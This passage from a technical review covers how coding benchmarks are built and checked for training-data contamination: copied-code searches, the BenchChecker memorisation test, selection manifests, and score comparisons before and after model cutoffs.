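The simplest check needs no language model. If a test run on the code before the fix stops with an error because a function or attribute doesn't exist, the model may have to guess a name. SWE-rebench's benchmark excludes tasks with such errors. The rule should catch the Pylint task with `get_annotation`, because its tests import that function. It would miss the "0-0-0" task and remove some fair ones, such as a task to repair a broken import.

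Older automated ratings are less useful. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on human reviews to predict whether a task's tests were sound. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. When it predicted whether the issue was clear, it was right 79% of the time, which was no better than always giving the more common answer. The pair of judges that Aggarwal and Hu used seems much more accurate, and asking each model once per task is affordable even for thousands of tasks.

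A builder can drop a faulty task or repair it. The easiest repair is to add the missing name to the description, but this may give away part of the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines this trade-off on 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks by rating whether a reader could work out the names from the issue or the existing code. Names that a reader could work out don't need to be added.

Changing the tests takes more care. *Longtail-SWE* loosened one test that had required text to be stored in a particular format, and three patches by Claude Opus then passed. It tightened another because a patch had passed while leaving five instances of the problem in place. It also hid parts of the description in 56 of its 202 tasks because they hinted at the solution. After any such change, the builder should rerun the tests on the unfixed project, the reference patch and a few patches known to be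 wrong.

Strict tests can also make a new benchmark look harder than it is. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench relied on automated checks, and models scored lower on them than on SWE-bench Verified. Faulty tasks could explain part of that difference, as could contamination of SWE-bench Verified.

### Saving the selection manifest

The last step is to save a selection manifest, the record that lets someone else repeat or check the selection. It has to be made at the time of selection because the inputs change. Zhang and colleagues found 8,577 Python projects with over 1,000 stars in April 2025, and the same search would return a different list today.

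The exact queries matter as much as the thresholds. "More than 200 issues and pull requests", for example, could mean 200 of each or 200 altogether, and only the query or the code can settle which. A useful manifest would contain:

- **The search:** the source, the exact query, the date and time it ran, and the number of results.
- **Each repository:** its address, creation date, stars, number of contributors, licence and main language on that date.
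- **Each rejected repository:** the first rule it failed or, if installation failed, the error.
- **Each task:** the dates of the issue, pull request and merge, the base commit, and the commits used to extract the patch.
- **The environment:** the package versions, the cutoff date for packages, the test command, and the identifier of the Docker image.
- **The test conditions:** which history remained in the repository, and which internet addresses the agent could reach.

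Builders often leave out the rejected repositories, but without them nobody can tell whether a particular step removed young, small or unusual projects. If the builder holds out some tasks, the public manifest should omit their commits and issue numbers, since anyone could use those to find the fixes. The builder can instead publish a hash of the full manifest and release the file when the tasks are retired. Anyone can then confirm that the selection did not change after the models' results were known.

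## Testing whether the selected code was seen anyway

A task can pass the date rule and still have an old answer, because a repository created last month may contain code that its developers copied from an older project. Benchmark builders can check for this by searching public code collections for copies of the selected files, or by asking a model to complete the code and counting how often it produces words it could hardly have guessed. The search needs a collection that anyone can download, while the completion test also works on models whose training data is secret.

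### How new repositories come to hold old code

Copying between projects is very common. In *Beyond Dependencies*, Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024) traced file versions across 108 million open-source projects, not counting forks, and found that 80% of the projects had at least one file that had appeared earlier in another project. Developers were more likely to copy files from popular projects, but at least half of the copied files came from small and medium-sized ones, so checking only against famous projects would miss many copies. An older study by Lopes and colleagues, summarised in *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), found that 70% of the code in 4.5 million GitHub projects consisted of copies of earlier files.

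Jahanshahi and colleagues also asked developers why they had copied a file. Of 162 answers, 39 mentioned a specific function the developer needed, 16 mentioned learning (including school assignments), 14 a template or starting point, and 11 a library. Some copying is automatic. *Jupyter Notebooks on GitHub* (2020), reviewing earlier research, reports that most near-identical Python files in one sample were start-up code that the web framework Django generates.

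| Old code in a new repository | How it gets there | Does a text search find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bundled library | Developers save a library's files inside their own project, often to fix its version | Yes, usually as exact copies |
| Template | A framework or starter project supplies the first files | Yes, mostly as near-duplicates |
| Course project | Students upload solutions built on the same starter code each year | Partly |
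| Renamed copy | Someone uploads an old project under a new name and may rename its functions | Only if few names changed |
| Port | Developers rewrite a project in another programming language | No |

Bundled libraries are the easiest to remove because they tend to sit in folders with standard names such as `vendor` or `node_modules`. Ports are the hardest because every line is new text, even though a model trained on the original has already seen the design, the algorithms and probably many of the function names.

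A benchmark builder can look up a file's earliest known commit, as Jahanshahi and Mockus did when they traced licences. This gives only a minimum age for the code, because that commit may itself be a copy. Jahanshahi and colleagues surveyed 127 developers whose commits appeared to be the first for a file, and 39% said they had copied the file from elsewhere.

### Searching an open corpus for copies

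The search that takes the least computation compares hashes to find exact copies, as Katzy and colleagues did for The Heap. It misses files that have been edited and functions that a developer has copied into a new file. According to *On the Nature of Code Cloning in Open-Source Java Projects* (2021), only 2.3% of the pairs of identical methods in unconnected projects came from identical files. Builders should therefore search for individual functions too, starting with the one that contains the answer.

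Near-duplicate search allows for small edits. It uses the same Jaccard similarity *J* as The Heap, which is the number of different pieces that two texts share, divided by the number of different pieces in both together. For example, if the pieces are pairs of neighbouring words and symbols, the line `if not name: raise ValueError` and a copy with `name` changed to `title` have five pairs each. They share three ("if not", ": raise" and "raise ValueError") out of seven different pairs in total, so *J* is 3/7, or 0.43, well below the usual threshold of 0.7.

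A longer passage can be edited more and still be matched. In a function of 100 words and symbols with no repeated pairs, changing a name that occurs once alters two of the 99 pairs and leaves *J* at 0.96. If the name occurs ten times in separate places, changing it alters 20 pairs and lowers *J* to 0.66, so the search misses the copy. A builder who suspects renaming can replace every variable name with the same placeholder before comparing, though this produces more false matches.

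Comparing every benchmark task with every file in a corpus this way would take too long, so most searches use two shortcuts:

- **MinHash** replaces each set of pieces with a short list of numbers. A program runs every piece through a hash function, keeps the smallest result, and repeats this with, say, 128 different functions. The chance that two texts share the same smallest result equals their similarity, so the share of the 128 numbers that agree is an estimate of *J*. At a true similarity of 0.7, the typical error is about 0.04.
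- **Locality-sensitive hashing** splits this list into bands and compares two texts only if they agree on every number in at least one band. With 25 bands of five numbers, a pair with a similarity of 0.7 has a 99% chance of being compared, while a pair with a similarity of 0.2 has less than a 1% chance.

Someone then has to read the matches to check whether they contain the answer to the task, since a near-duplicate may be an older version without the fix.

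### LessLeak-Bench: 83 benchmarks against one corpus

In LessLeak-Bench, published in February 2025, Zhou and colleagues carried out the largest search of this kind. They compared 83 software engineering benchmarks with the Python, Java and C/C++ files in the original StarCoder model's training data, about 46 million files from GitHub repositories dated 2015 to 2022. This took 1.7 trillion comparisons. They used pairs of words as pieces and a threshold of 0.7.

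The search flagged 6,691 pairs. Two of eight experienced programmers reviewed each pair, and a third settled any disagreement. They confirmed 1,950 pairs, or 29%, as duplicates. The share varied widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Flagged pairs | Confirmed pairs | Leaked tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs (Python) | 84 | 84 | 100% |
| BigCloneBench (Java) | 667 | 513 | 55.7% |
| BugsInPy (Python) | 322 | 56 | 11.0% |
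| SWE-bench (Python) | 2,175 | 221 | 8.7% |
| CodeReview (Java part) | 1,330 | 0 | 0% |

Every pair the automatic search flagged in the Java part of CodeReview was a false match, so a builder who trusted the search would have removed many sound tasks.

The average leakage rates were 4.8% for Python, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C/C++. Without the QuixBugs benchmark, the Python average falls to about 2%, and without BigCloneBench, the Java average falls to about 0.7%. Nearly all of BigCloneBench's leaked samples came from one repository, a copy of the search software Elasticsearch. Repositories of solutions to programming puzzles caused most of the leakage in several other benchmarks, so benchmark builders choosing new projects should exclude repositories with names like "leetcode" (a puzzle website) or "data-structures".

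Zhou and colleagues also tested whether leaked tasks were easier for a model to solve. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, a StarCoder model with 7 billion parameters solved 4.4% of the leaked problems on the first attempt, compared with 0.9% of the others. This is weak evidence because APPS had only 108 leaked problems, and 4.4% of those is fewer than five.

These results are for a corpus that ended in 2022, and most of the low rates would probably be higher against a newer one. A benchmark written in 2023 could hardly have leaked into that corpus, so a rate of 0% is no evidence about whether a model trained in 2026 has seen it.

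No search of this kind can cover a corpus that its owner keeps secret. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the largest open corpus instead, which reduces the risk but can't remove it. If a function from a "new" project appears in a public collection that ended before the model's cutoff, the function is older than the cutoff and the task breaks the date rule, whichever files the company collected. Finding no match is much weaker evidence, since an older copy may be in a repository that the open corpus left out.

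### BenchChecker's first stage: can the model complete the code?

BenchChecker, the tool that Wu and colleagues built, tests the model itself. The first stage estimates whether the model trained on the repository:

1. Find material that repeats within the repository, such as copied blocks of code, recurring comments and licence notices, or words that keep appearing together. Models are more likely to memorise text that they have seen several times.
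2. Within this material, choose target words that few other repositories contain. In one example, the name `enableTypeCheck` repeatedly follows `getOptions`.
3. Favour targets that the preceding code doesn't give away. A small language model tries to predict each one, and a target that surprises it is hard to guess. A small model is useful here because it has memorised less.
4. Give the tested model the code up to the target and collect many completions. If any of them reproduces the target exactly, count a hit.
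5. Work out how likely that number of hits would be if the model had never seen the repository.

All three selection rules matter. With them, the first stage found every SWE-bench Verified project in StarCoder's training data and wrongly flagged none of the unseen repositories. Without the repetition rule, it found only 43% of those projects. When Wu and colleagues allowed common words as targets, it wrongly flagged 49% of the unseen repositories, and when they allowed easily guessed targets, it wrongly flagged 32%.

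The last step is a binomial test, the same calculation that shows whether a coin has landed heads suspiciously often. If *n* is the number of queries, *k* the number of hits and *P*₀ the chance of a hit on unseen code, then

*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *P*₀ⁱ (1 − *P*₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* queries out of *n*. Suppose a model gets 5 hits in 20 queries on a Python repository. For Python, a chance rate of about 0.08 worked best, so an average of 1.6 hits would be expected from guessing. The formula gives *p* ≈ 0.018, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Four hits would give about 0.07 and would not be enough.

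The chance rate makes a large difference. Java code is more regular and easier to guess, and the best rate for it was about 0.2. At that rate, the same 5 hits in 20 queries on a Java repository give *p* ≈ 0.37, which is no evidence that the model saw the code. Stronger models also guess better, so a rate that suits StarCoder may be too low for a current model. Wu and colleagues estimated the rate separately for each commercial model they tested, using repositories from after its cutoff. Anyone who applies the test should do the same and choose calibration projects that don't contain much copied code.

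The value of *p* is less exact than the formula suggests, partly because BenchChecker gives more weight to hits on words that are rare and hard to guess. The weighted total is therefore not a simple count, and Wu and colleagues treat *p* as a score for the strength of the evidence.

The formula also assumes that queries are independent, although snippets from one repository often resemble each other. Six hits in 20 independent queries would give *p* ≈ 0.004. If the queries came in pairs that always succeeded or failed together, the same result would amount to three hits in ten, and *p* would be about 0.04. BenchChecker removes near-identical queries to limit this problem, but some correlation remains.

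A result above 0.05 doesn't show that the model hasn't seen a repository. If a model could complete a fifth of the snippets in a Python project from memory, it would still get fewer than 5 hits in 20 queries about 63% of the time. Small, young projects are even harder to test because they contain little repeated material to make queries from.

### The second stage: was the patch in the snapshot?

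If the first stage suggests that the model was trained on the repository, the second stage checks, without querying the model, whether the fix was in the project at the model's cutoff. BenchChecker removes comments from the reference patch, finds the corresponding function in the cutoff snapshot, and compares the two using a model that measures similarity in meaning. If every part of the patch has a close match, it marks the task as contaminated. If the comparison is inconclusive, it inserts the snapshot's version of the function into the buggy project and runs the tests. If they pass, the snapshot contained an equivalent fix.

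The second stage suits old benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified better than newly selected code. A repository created after the cutoff has no snapshot from the cutoff to inspect, so only the first stage applies to it. For a recent fix in an older project, the second stage is a useful check on the date rule because it can show that an earlier commit had already made the fix.

### Accuracy, and why simpler measures fail on single tasks

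Researchers have several simpler measures for deciding whether a text was in a model's training data, a problem known as membership inference. All of them start from the probabilities that a model assigns to each word:

- **Loss** is the model's average surprise at the text. Low loss suggests that the model has seen it.
- **Zlib** divides the loss by the text's size after ordinary file compression, so that repetitive text doesn't look memorised.
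- **Min-K%** averages only the words that the model found least likely.
- **The reference method** compares the model's loss with that of a second model.

Wu and colleagues compared these measures with BenchChecker on models whose training data they could search. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen contaminated item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect measure gives 1. The results below are for StarCoder2 on GrowingBugs, the largest of the six benchmarks.

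| Measure | Was this task's fix in the training data? | Was this repository in the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.490 | 0.850 |
| Zlib | 0.507 | 0.800 |
| Min-K% | 0.499 | 0.866 |
| Reference method | 0.519 | 0.736 |
| BenchChecker | 0.838 | 0.863 |

For single tasks, the simpler measures did no better than guessing. A fix is often too small to affect them. In the Astropy fix that replaced `1` with `right`, the scores were almost the same before and after the change. Zhou and colleagues found much the same with perplexity. They ranked 1,300 samples, half of them leaked, and usually only 40% to 50% of those with the lowest perplexity had leaked.

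BenchChecker did better on some of the other benchmarks, with an AUC above 0.9 on SWE-bench Verified, BugsInPy and the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench. With StarCoder2 on SWE-bench Verified, it caught 97.9% of the contaminated tasks and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones. The comparison with the other measures is somewhat uneven, because they use only the model, while BenchChecker's second stage uses the project's history. A builder would get most of the same benefit by assuming that every famous project was in the training data and then checking the snapshot. When Wu and colleagues tested commercial models, the first stage flagged every project in both benchmarks for every model.

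The repository results are more relevant to newly selected projects, and the simpler measures are competitive on them. Min-K% matched BenchChecker on GrowingBugs. If a model's probabilities are available, Min-K% is much less work and seems a sensible first check, at least for Java. The main reason to use BenchChecker is that few commercial models provide these probabilities. All the repository figures may somewhat overstate how well the measures work, because most of the unseen repositories were newer projects that the team had added for the test, so a measure could do well partly by distinguishing old code from new.

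Sources disagree about which version of The Stack was used to train the original StarCoder. Wu and colleagues say it was v2, whereas Zhou and colleagues say it was the first version. This disagreement doesn't affect the StarCoder2 results.

### RepoBench: signs of memory in repositories newer than the cutoff

Wu and colleagues also applied the first stage to RepoBench, the code-completion benchmark that selects repositories by creation date. They used 580 repositories created between 6 October and 31 December 2023, with 5,054 questions, and tested three models whose reported cutoffs had minimal overlap with that period. If selecting by creation date were enough to exclude code the models had seen, they should have recognised almost none of these projects.

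| Model | Repositories with *p* below 0.05 | Share | Repositories with no hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B | 78 | 13.4% | 292 |
| DeepSeekCoderV2-Lite | 82 | 14.1% | 278 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 11.7% | 290 |

Wu and colleagues round this to about 15% of repositories showing strong signs of memorisation. Even if the test worked perfectly, some of these would be false alarms, because at a threshold of 0.05, chance alone could flag up to 29 of 580 unseen repositories. That leaves at least 39 to 53 repositories per model, or roughly 7% to 9%, that chance doesn't explain.

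One repository the test flagged for all three models, `xuechengzaixian`, combines several Java teaching projects. A project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018. The flagged repository's creation date was correct, but its code was at least five years older.

The models' completions were up to 60% more likely to match the original code exactly in flagged repositories than in the others. Contamination could explain this, but some of the difference would be expected without it, because the test and the benchmark both measure how well a model completes code from the same repository. Models would do well on both in projects full of standard code.

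### What a hit proves

A hit shows that the model produced a rare word without much help, but not where the model learned it. In the validation tests, reused code caused 90.3% of the first stage's false positives. For example, one Java project from after the cutoff took its basic structure from older business software. The models had never seen the project's repository, but they correctly supplied rare names such as `AuthorizationScope` because they had seen the older code.

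Wu and colleagues had to count these cases as errors because the first stage is meant to detect whether a repository was in the training data. A benchmark builder can use them as warnings, because old code is a problem whichever repository it came from. Old code matters most when it includes the answer. Some of the queries come from licence notices, comments and import statements, and being able to recite a licence notice doesn't help a model fix a bug. The builder should therefore save the location of each hit and compare it with the files the task uses.

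The test also misses contamination from text about the code. A model may have read the issue, or a discussion of the fix, without training on the repository. Questioning the model about the task, as OpenAI did in its February 2026 audit, catches some of these cases.

### Dropping, flagging or keeping a task

The rules below are stricter about the answer than about the code around it. "Flag" means that the task stays in the benchmark with a label, so that users can calculate scores with and without the task.

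| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The function or patch that the model must write matches code published before the cutoff | Drop |
| The model supplies a rare name or line from the reference patch that nothing in the prompt suggests | Drop |
| The surrounding files match older code, but the answer does not | Flag |
| *p* is below 0.05 and some hits are in files that the task uses | Flag, then search for an older copy by hand |
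| The hits are only in licence notices, generated start-up code or bundled libraries | Keep |
| The project is a port | Drop tasks whose answer exists in the original, flag the rest |
| The dates are sound, and neither check finds anything | Keep |

A low *p* alone isn't a good reason to drop a project, because testing hundreds of repositories will produce some false alarms. A threshold of 0.01 would reduce the expected number of false alarms among 580 unseen repositories from at most 29 to about 6. In the Python example with 20 queries, this threshold would require six hits instead of five.

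A task dropped because of one model's hits should be dropped for every model in the comparison. Otherwise the models are tested on different tasks, and a model that is good at completing code may lose tasks it would have solved without having seen the code. A match with older code is simpler to handle, because the answer can be given the older code's date and the usual eligibility rule applied to each model. The selection manifest should record that date, the corpus version, the similarity threshold and the queries, so that others can repeat both checks when a new model or a larger corpus appears.

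## Do models score lower on code written after their cutoff?

If a date rule keeps out answers that models have memorised, models should score lower on tasks dated after their cutoff than on similar older tasks. Researchers have found such drops, some very large, on programming-contest problems. On tasks from real repositories, most differences are small enough to be due to chance, and one study found higher scores on newer code. These comparisons are hard to interpret because newer tasks can be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to training data.

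### What a fair comparison needs

In a hypothetical example, a benchmark builder has one batch of tasks from 2023 and another from 2025. Model A has a 2022 cutoff, so its training data includes neither batch. Model B has a 2024 cutoff, so its training data could include the first.

| Model | 2023 tasks | 2025 tasks | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (saw neither batch) | 50% | 40% | −10 |
| B (could have seen the 2023 tasks) | 70% | 50% | −20 |

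Looking only at model B, a builder might blame contamination for the whole 20-point drop. But model A dropped by 10 points without having seen either batch, so the 2025 tasks must be harder. If they are harder for both models by the same amount, the estimated contamination effect is

(70 − 50) − (50 − 40) = 10 points.

This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the change in difficulty affects both models equally. That assumption often fails when one model is much stronger. If model B had scored 95% on the old batch and 90% on the new one, the formula would give −5 points because a model near 100% has little room to change, which would wrongly suggest that seeing the answers lowered its score. Comparing odds instead of percentages reduces this problem. Model A's odds fell by a third, from 1 to 0.67. If the harder tasks also cut model B's odds by a third, a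 model that scores 90% on the new batch should have scored about 93% on the old one. Model B's 95% is about 2 points higher, and that difference is the estimated effect of contamination. With the figures in the table, both methods give 10 points.

It is therefore best to compare two models of similar strength, but this is difficult because the model with the earlier cutoff is usually weaker. Both batches should also come from the same projects, pass through the same checks and run with the same agent software.

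The comparison needs many tasks because it combines the errors of four scores. With 150 tasks per batch, the 95% margin on the 10-point estimate is about ±16 points. The margin would exclude zero with about 370 tasks per batch, though somewhat fewer may be enough because both models attempt the same tasks. Few published comparisons of recent repository tasks are that large.

### Drops on contest problems

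*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2025) contains 612 problems from the contest websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Each problem has a contest date between May 2023 and August 2024, so the researchers could track a model's score by contest date.

On LeetCode problems, several models' scores fell sharply around their cutoff or release dates. A DeepSeek model released in September 2023 did much worse on problems published after August, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse on problems published after its official cutoff in November. The base version of the DeepSeek model, not yet trained to follow instructions, fell from about 60% on the May problems to about 0% on the September ones. Codestral solved 36.5% of the problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

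The timing makes contamination a likely explanation. If LeetCode had started setting harder problems in September 2023, GPT-4o's score should have dropped then too, but it dropped about two months later. The scores are noisy because each two-month period had only about 40 LeetCode problems, but a fall from 60% to 0% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Scores on AtCoder problems, however, stayed fairly stable for every model, perhaps because fewer AtCoder solutions were in the training data. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large showed no significant change over time on any of the problems. Jain and colleagues list one Claude 3 model both among those whose scores dropped and among those whose scores did not, so its result is unclear. The 2023 natural experiment found a similar drop on Codeforces, but the models in both studies are now old.

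*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o in four programming languages. It solved 52.0% of the Java problems published before its cutoff but 32.8% of the later ones, and its Scala score dropped from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data, its scores were low throughout and changed little. If the newer problems were just harder, the OCaml and Haskell scores should have fallen too. But low scores have less room to fall, so comparing languages gives weaker evidence than comparing GPT-4o with a second model.

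#### Rewritten questions can hide exposure

The wording of a question affects whether scores drop after the cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers, then tested eight models on them. Scores averaged 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after a model's cutoff. Contamination can't explain a rise, so the newer questions were probably a little easier.

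The researchers also made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of such papers. Three older models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on abstracts published after their cutoffs, and three newer models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower. Having a language model rewrite the LiveCodeBench problems removed the post-cutoff drop on that benchmark.

A flat score is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the source material. The model may have trained on it without benefiting from it when it appeared in a new form. This is partly reassuring for benchmark builders, because exposure that doesn't help a model does little to distort its score. But most repository benchmarks use the original issue text, so they are closer to the fill-in-the-blank questions.

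### BenchChecker's filtered leaderboard

Wu and colleagues looked for a cutoff effect in SWE-bench Verified without collecting new tasks. They took leaderboard results as of October 2025 and, for each model, used BenchChecker to remove every task whose fix was already in the project's code at the model's cutoff. They then compared the model's resolved rate on the remaining tasks with its rate on all 500.

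GPT-4, the only 2023 model, had a relative fall of 42.5%. Of the six 2025 models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed had the smallest fall, at 5.2%, and the other five had falls of 8.7% to 14.7%. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalise better.

But the remaining tasks were also harder. Tasks that reviewers expected to take an engineer one to four hours made up 8% of the full benchmark but about 14% of the filtered sets. The "expected" column below uses the published counts to adjust for this. It shows the success rate each model would have on the remaining tasks if it did as well at each difficulty level as it did in the full benchmark.

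| Model | All 500 tasks | Expected on remaining tasks | Actual on remaining tasks | Unexplained gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 22.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% | 7 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 47.2% | 44.1% | 33.3% | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 63.2% | 60.2% | 53.9% | 6 |
| Doubao-Seed (2025) | 78.8% | 76.3% | 74.7% | 2 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 71.8% | 68.7% | 64.4% | 4 |

Difficulty explains more than half of Doubao-Seed's drop but only about a quarter of GPT-4's. The drop seems smaller for the newest models, but this trend is much weaker than it looks in the relative figures. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both lost a little over 9 points before the adjustment for difficulty, which is 42.5% of GPT-4's low score but only 14.7% of Claude's. A smaller drop also doesn't mean that a strong model memorised less, because it can solve most of the tasks anyway and so may gain less from a memorised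 answer.

The results for harder tasks are based on very few cases. Wu and colleagues report that all ten leading entries fell by more than 20% in relative terms on the one-to-four-hour tasks. For one of the Claude Sonnet 4 entries, the resolved rate fell from 14 of 42 to 6 of 25, and two more successes would have almost closed the gap.

The filter also doesn't select newer tasks. Most of the fixes date from before 2023, and a task usually passes the filter because developers later rewrote the corrected code. Code that needs frequent rewriting may be harder to repair, which would exaggerate the effect of contamination. But the training data may still contain the fix, in an older copy of the project or in a discussion, which would understate the effect.

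SWE-bench Verified is no longer much use for this kind of analysis. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score had reached 97.00% (485 of 500 tasks) by September 2026. OpenAI had found serious faults in about 82 tasks, so the leading model must have passed at least about 67 of those. Passing that many suggests the model had learned details that the task descriptions leave out, although some faulty tests can still accept a good solution.

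### Recent tasks from real repositories

Zhang and colleagues, who built SWE-bench-Live, ran the open-source coding agent OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their benchmark and on the older SWE-bench Verified. The agent resolved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. The researchers see this as a possible sign of overfitting to the older benchmark.

The two benchmarks differ in too many other ways for the 24-point gap to measure contamination. People reviewed the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, whereas SWE-bench-Live relied on automated checks. The size of the fix also matters. On SWE-bench-Live, the agent solved 48% of tasks whose reference patch changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those involving at least three files or more than 100 lines. The average SWE-bench-Live patch changes 103 lines, with a median of 24, while nearly a third of SWE-bench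 Verified tasks need only one or two changed lines.

Scores within SWE-bench-Live also give little evidence that date has a large effect. They stayed fairly flat from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, apart from a small, temporary dip at the end of 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so it could have trained on much of the code from early 2024. If exposure to merged fixes alone explained the 24-point gap, the model should have done much better on those earlier tasks than on later ones. Models could still have an advantage on SWE-bench Verified, because people have published copies of its tasks and discussed them widely.

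Zhang and colleagues also compared tasks from projects already in SWE-bench with tasks from other projects. The agent resolved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from SWE-bench projects and 18.89% of the 1,103 others. The 4-point difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The SWE-bench projects were on average more than three times as large, which normally makes tasks harder, so the real advantage of familiarity may be greater. But a model can benefit from knowing a project well without having seen any of the fixes.

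#### SWE-rebench's January and spring tasks

Badertdinov and colleagues come closer to the design with a control model. They ran every model five times with the same agent software, on tasks from January 2025 and from March and April 2025. They also tested seven open models on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives resolved rates for those seven and for GPT-4.1.

| Model | Released after 1 March 2025? | SWE-bench Verified | January tasks | March–April tasks |
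|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | Not tested | 31.1% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Yes | 39.7% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3-1226 | No | 35.2% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.1% | 8.2% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 16.0% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 11.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Yes | 8.8% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | No | 4.9% | 2.7% | 3.2% |

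Badertdinov and colleagues single out only GPT-4.1 for a noticeable decline. The two DeepSeek models make a better test because they are versions of the same model and have similar scores. The December 2024 version came out before any of these tasks existed, and its score rose 2.8 points between the two periods. The March 2025 version could have been trained on the January tasks, and its score fell 0.4 points. The difference between these changes, 3.2 points, is the estimated contamination effect. Using the December version as the control for GPT-4.1 gives an estimate of 7.2 points, but those two models differ considerably in strength.

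Neither estimate is reliable. The published standard errors, mostly between 0.5 and 2 points, cover how much a model's score varies between runs but not how much it depends on which issues developers happened to report in each period. The percentages imply only about 117 tasks in January and 105 in March and April, so the margin of error on GPT-4.1's 4.4-point drop could be as large as ±12 points. It is also unclear whether the models released after 1 March had trained on any code from January.

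All seven open models did worse on the March and April tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. All of them could have seen SWE-bench Verified, so there is no model known to be unexposed that could show whether the gap comes from contamination or from harder tasks. The DeepSeek pair again hints at contamination, because the later version gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and none on the new tasks. Further exposure to the old benchmark could explain this, but so could training aimed at that style of task.

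#### Tests with newer models

Two 2026 benchmarks split their tasks at each model's cutoff. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) collected 534 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They checked whether each patch stopped the crash, and had a language model judge whether the patch had the same structure and logic as the developers' fix. Agents matched the developers' fix up to 25% more often for bugs fixed before the cutoff than for bugs fixed after it.

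This measure suits the question because a bug often has several good fixes, and a model that remembers the original is more likely to reproduce it. All the bugs also come from one project, so a change in the mix of projects can't explain the result. The effect is probably smaller than it sounds, though, because only about 20% of patches matched overall. If the 25% is a relative difference, it amounts to roughly 4 or 5 percentage points. It is also the largest difference Huang and colleagues found. Simple bugs with one obvious fix could produce the same pattern if they were more common before the cutoff.

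*DoGBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write documentation for software users. It dates each of its 205 tasks by when a pull request was merged or an issue was opened, and compares quality scores on tasks from before and after each model's published cutoff.

| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.6 | 30.9 | −3.7 | −12.8 to 5.3 |
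| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.4 | 27.1 | −2.2 | −9.5 to 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.9 | 40.9 | −2.0 | −9.0 to 7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.3 | 44.0 | −0.3 | −6.6 to 6.7 |

All four models scored lower on code written after their cutoff, but every interval for the difference includes zero. The intervals are also too wide to rule out an effect of several points. The four results are not independent, because the models attempted the same tasks and a few hard recent ones would lower all the scores. Documentation may show less contamination than bug fixes, since there are many good ways to write it and a memorised version helps less. The models did not score consistently higher on projects with more than 5,000 stars than on those with fewer than 1,000.

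### Higher scores on newer code

Cao, Zhang and Cheung (2024), in *Concerned with Data Contamination?*, found that models scored higher on code written after their cutoff, the opposite of what a date rule predicts. They collected Python functions from 2018 to 2023 and drew a random sample of 384 from each year. They removed the last statement of each function and asked eight models to fill it in. A completion normally counted as correct only if it matched the original text exactly.

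The table gives pass@1, the share of functions completed correctly in a single attempt, for three of the models.

| Functions from | Source of the code | StarCoder | GPT-3.5 | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The Stack v2 | 30.7% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| 2019 | The Stack v2 | 30.5% | 30.2% | 49.0% |
| 2020 | The Stack v2 | 30.2% | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| 2021 | The Stack v2 | 29.4% | 31.8% | 53.4% |
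| 2022 | Both sources | 27.3% | 28.1% | 44.8% |
| 2023 | New projects with over 50 stars | 34.1% | 34.1% | 50.5% |
| After October 2023 | New projects with over 50 stars | 33.9% | 37.5% | 56.0% |

StarCoder's training data ended in March 2022, yet its score rose from 27.3% on functions from 2022 to 34.1% on those from 2023. This 6.8-point rise is about two standard errors, but 2022 was the model's worst year. The 2023 score is 3.9 points above the average for 2018 to 2021, or about 1.5 standard errors.

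In Cao and colleagues' study, all eight models scored higher on the sample from after October 2023 than on code from any year from 2018 to 2022. The results for the 2023 functions are weaker evidence. Cao and colleagues write that all the models did better on these than on earlier functions, but Copilot and three of the other models did better on functions from at least one earlier year.

The researchers suggest that AI assistants may have written much of the newer code, which would make it easier for other models to predict. They cite GitHub's 2022 statement that Copilot was writing nearly 40% of code in popular languages such as Python. That figure presumably covers only developers who used Copilot, so the share of all new code would have been lower. StarCoder also had lower perplexity on the 2023 functions, which fits the explanation but doesn't show who wrote the code.

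#### The change of source in 2022

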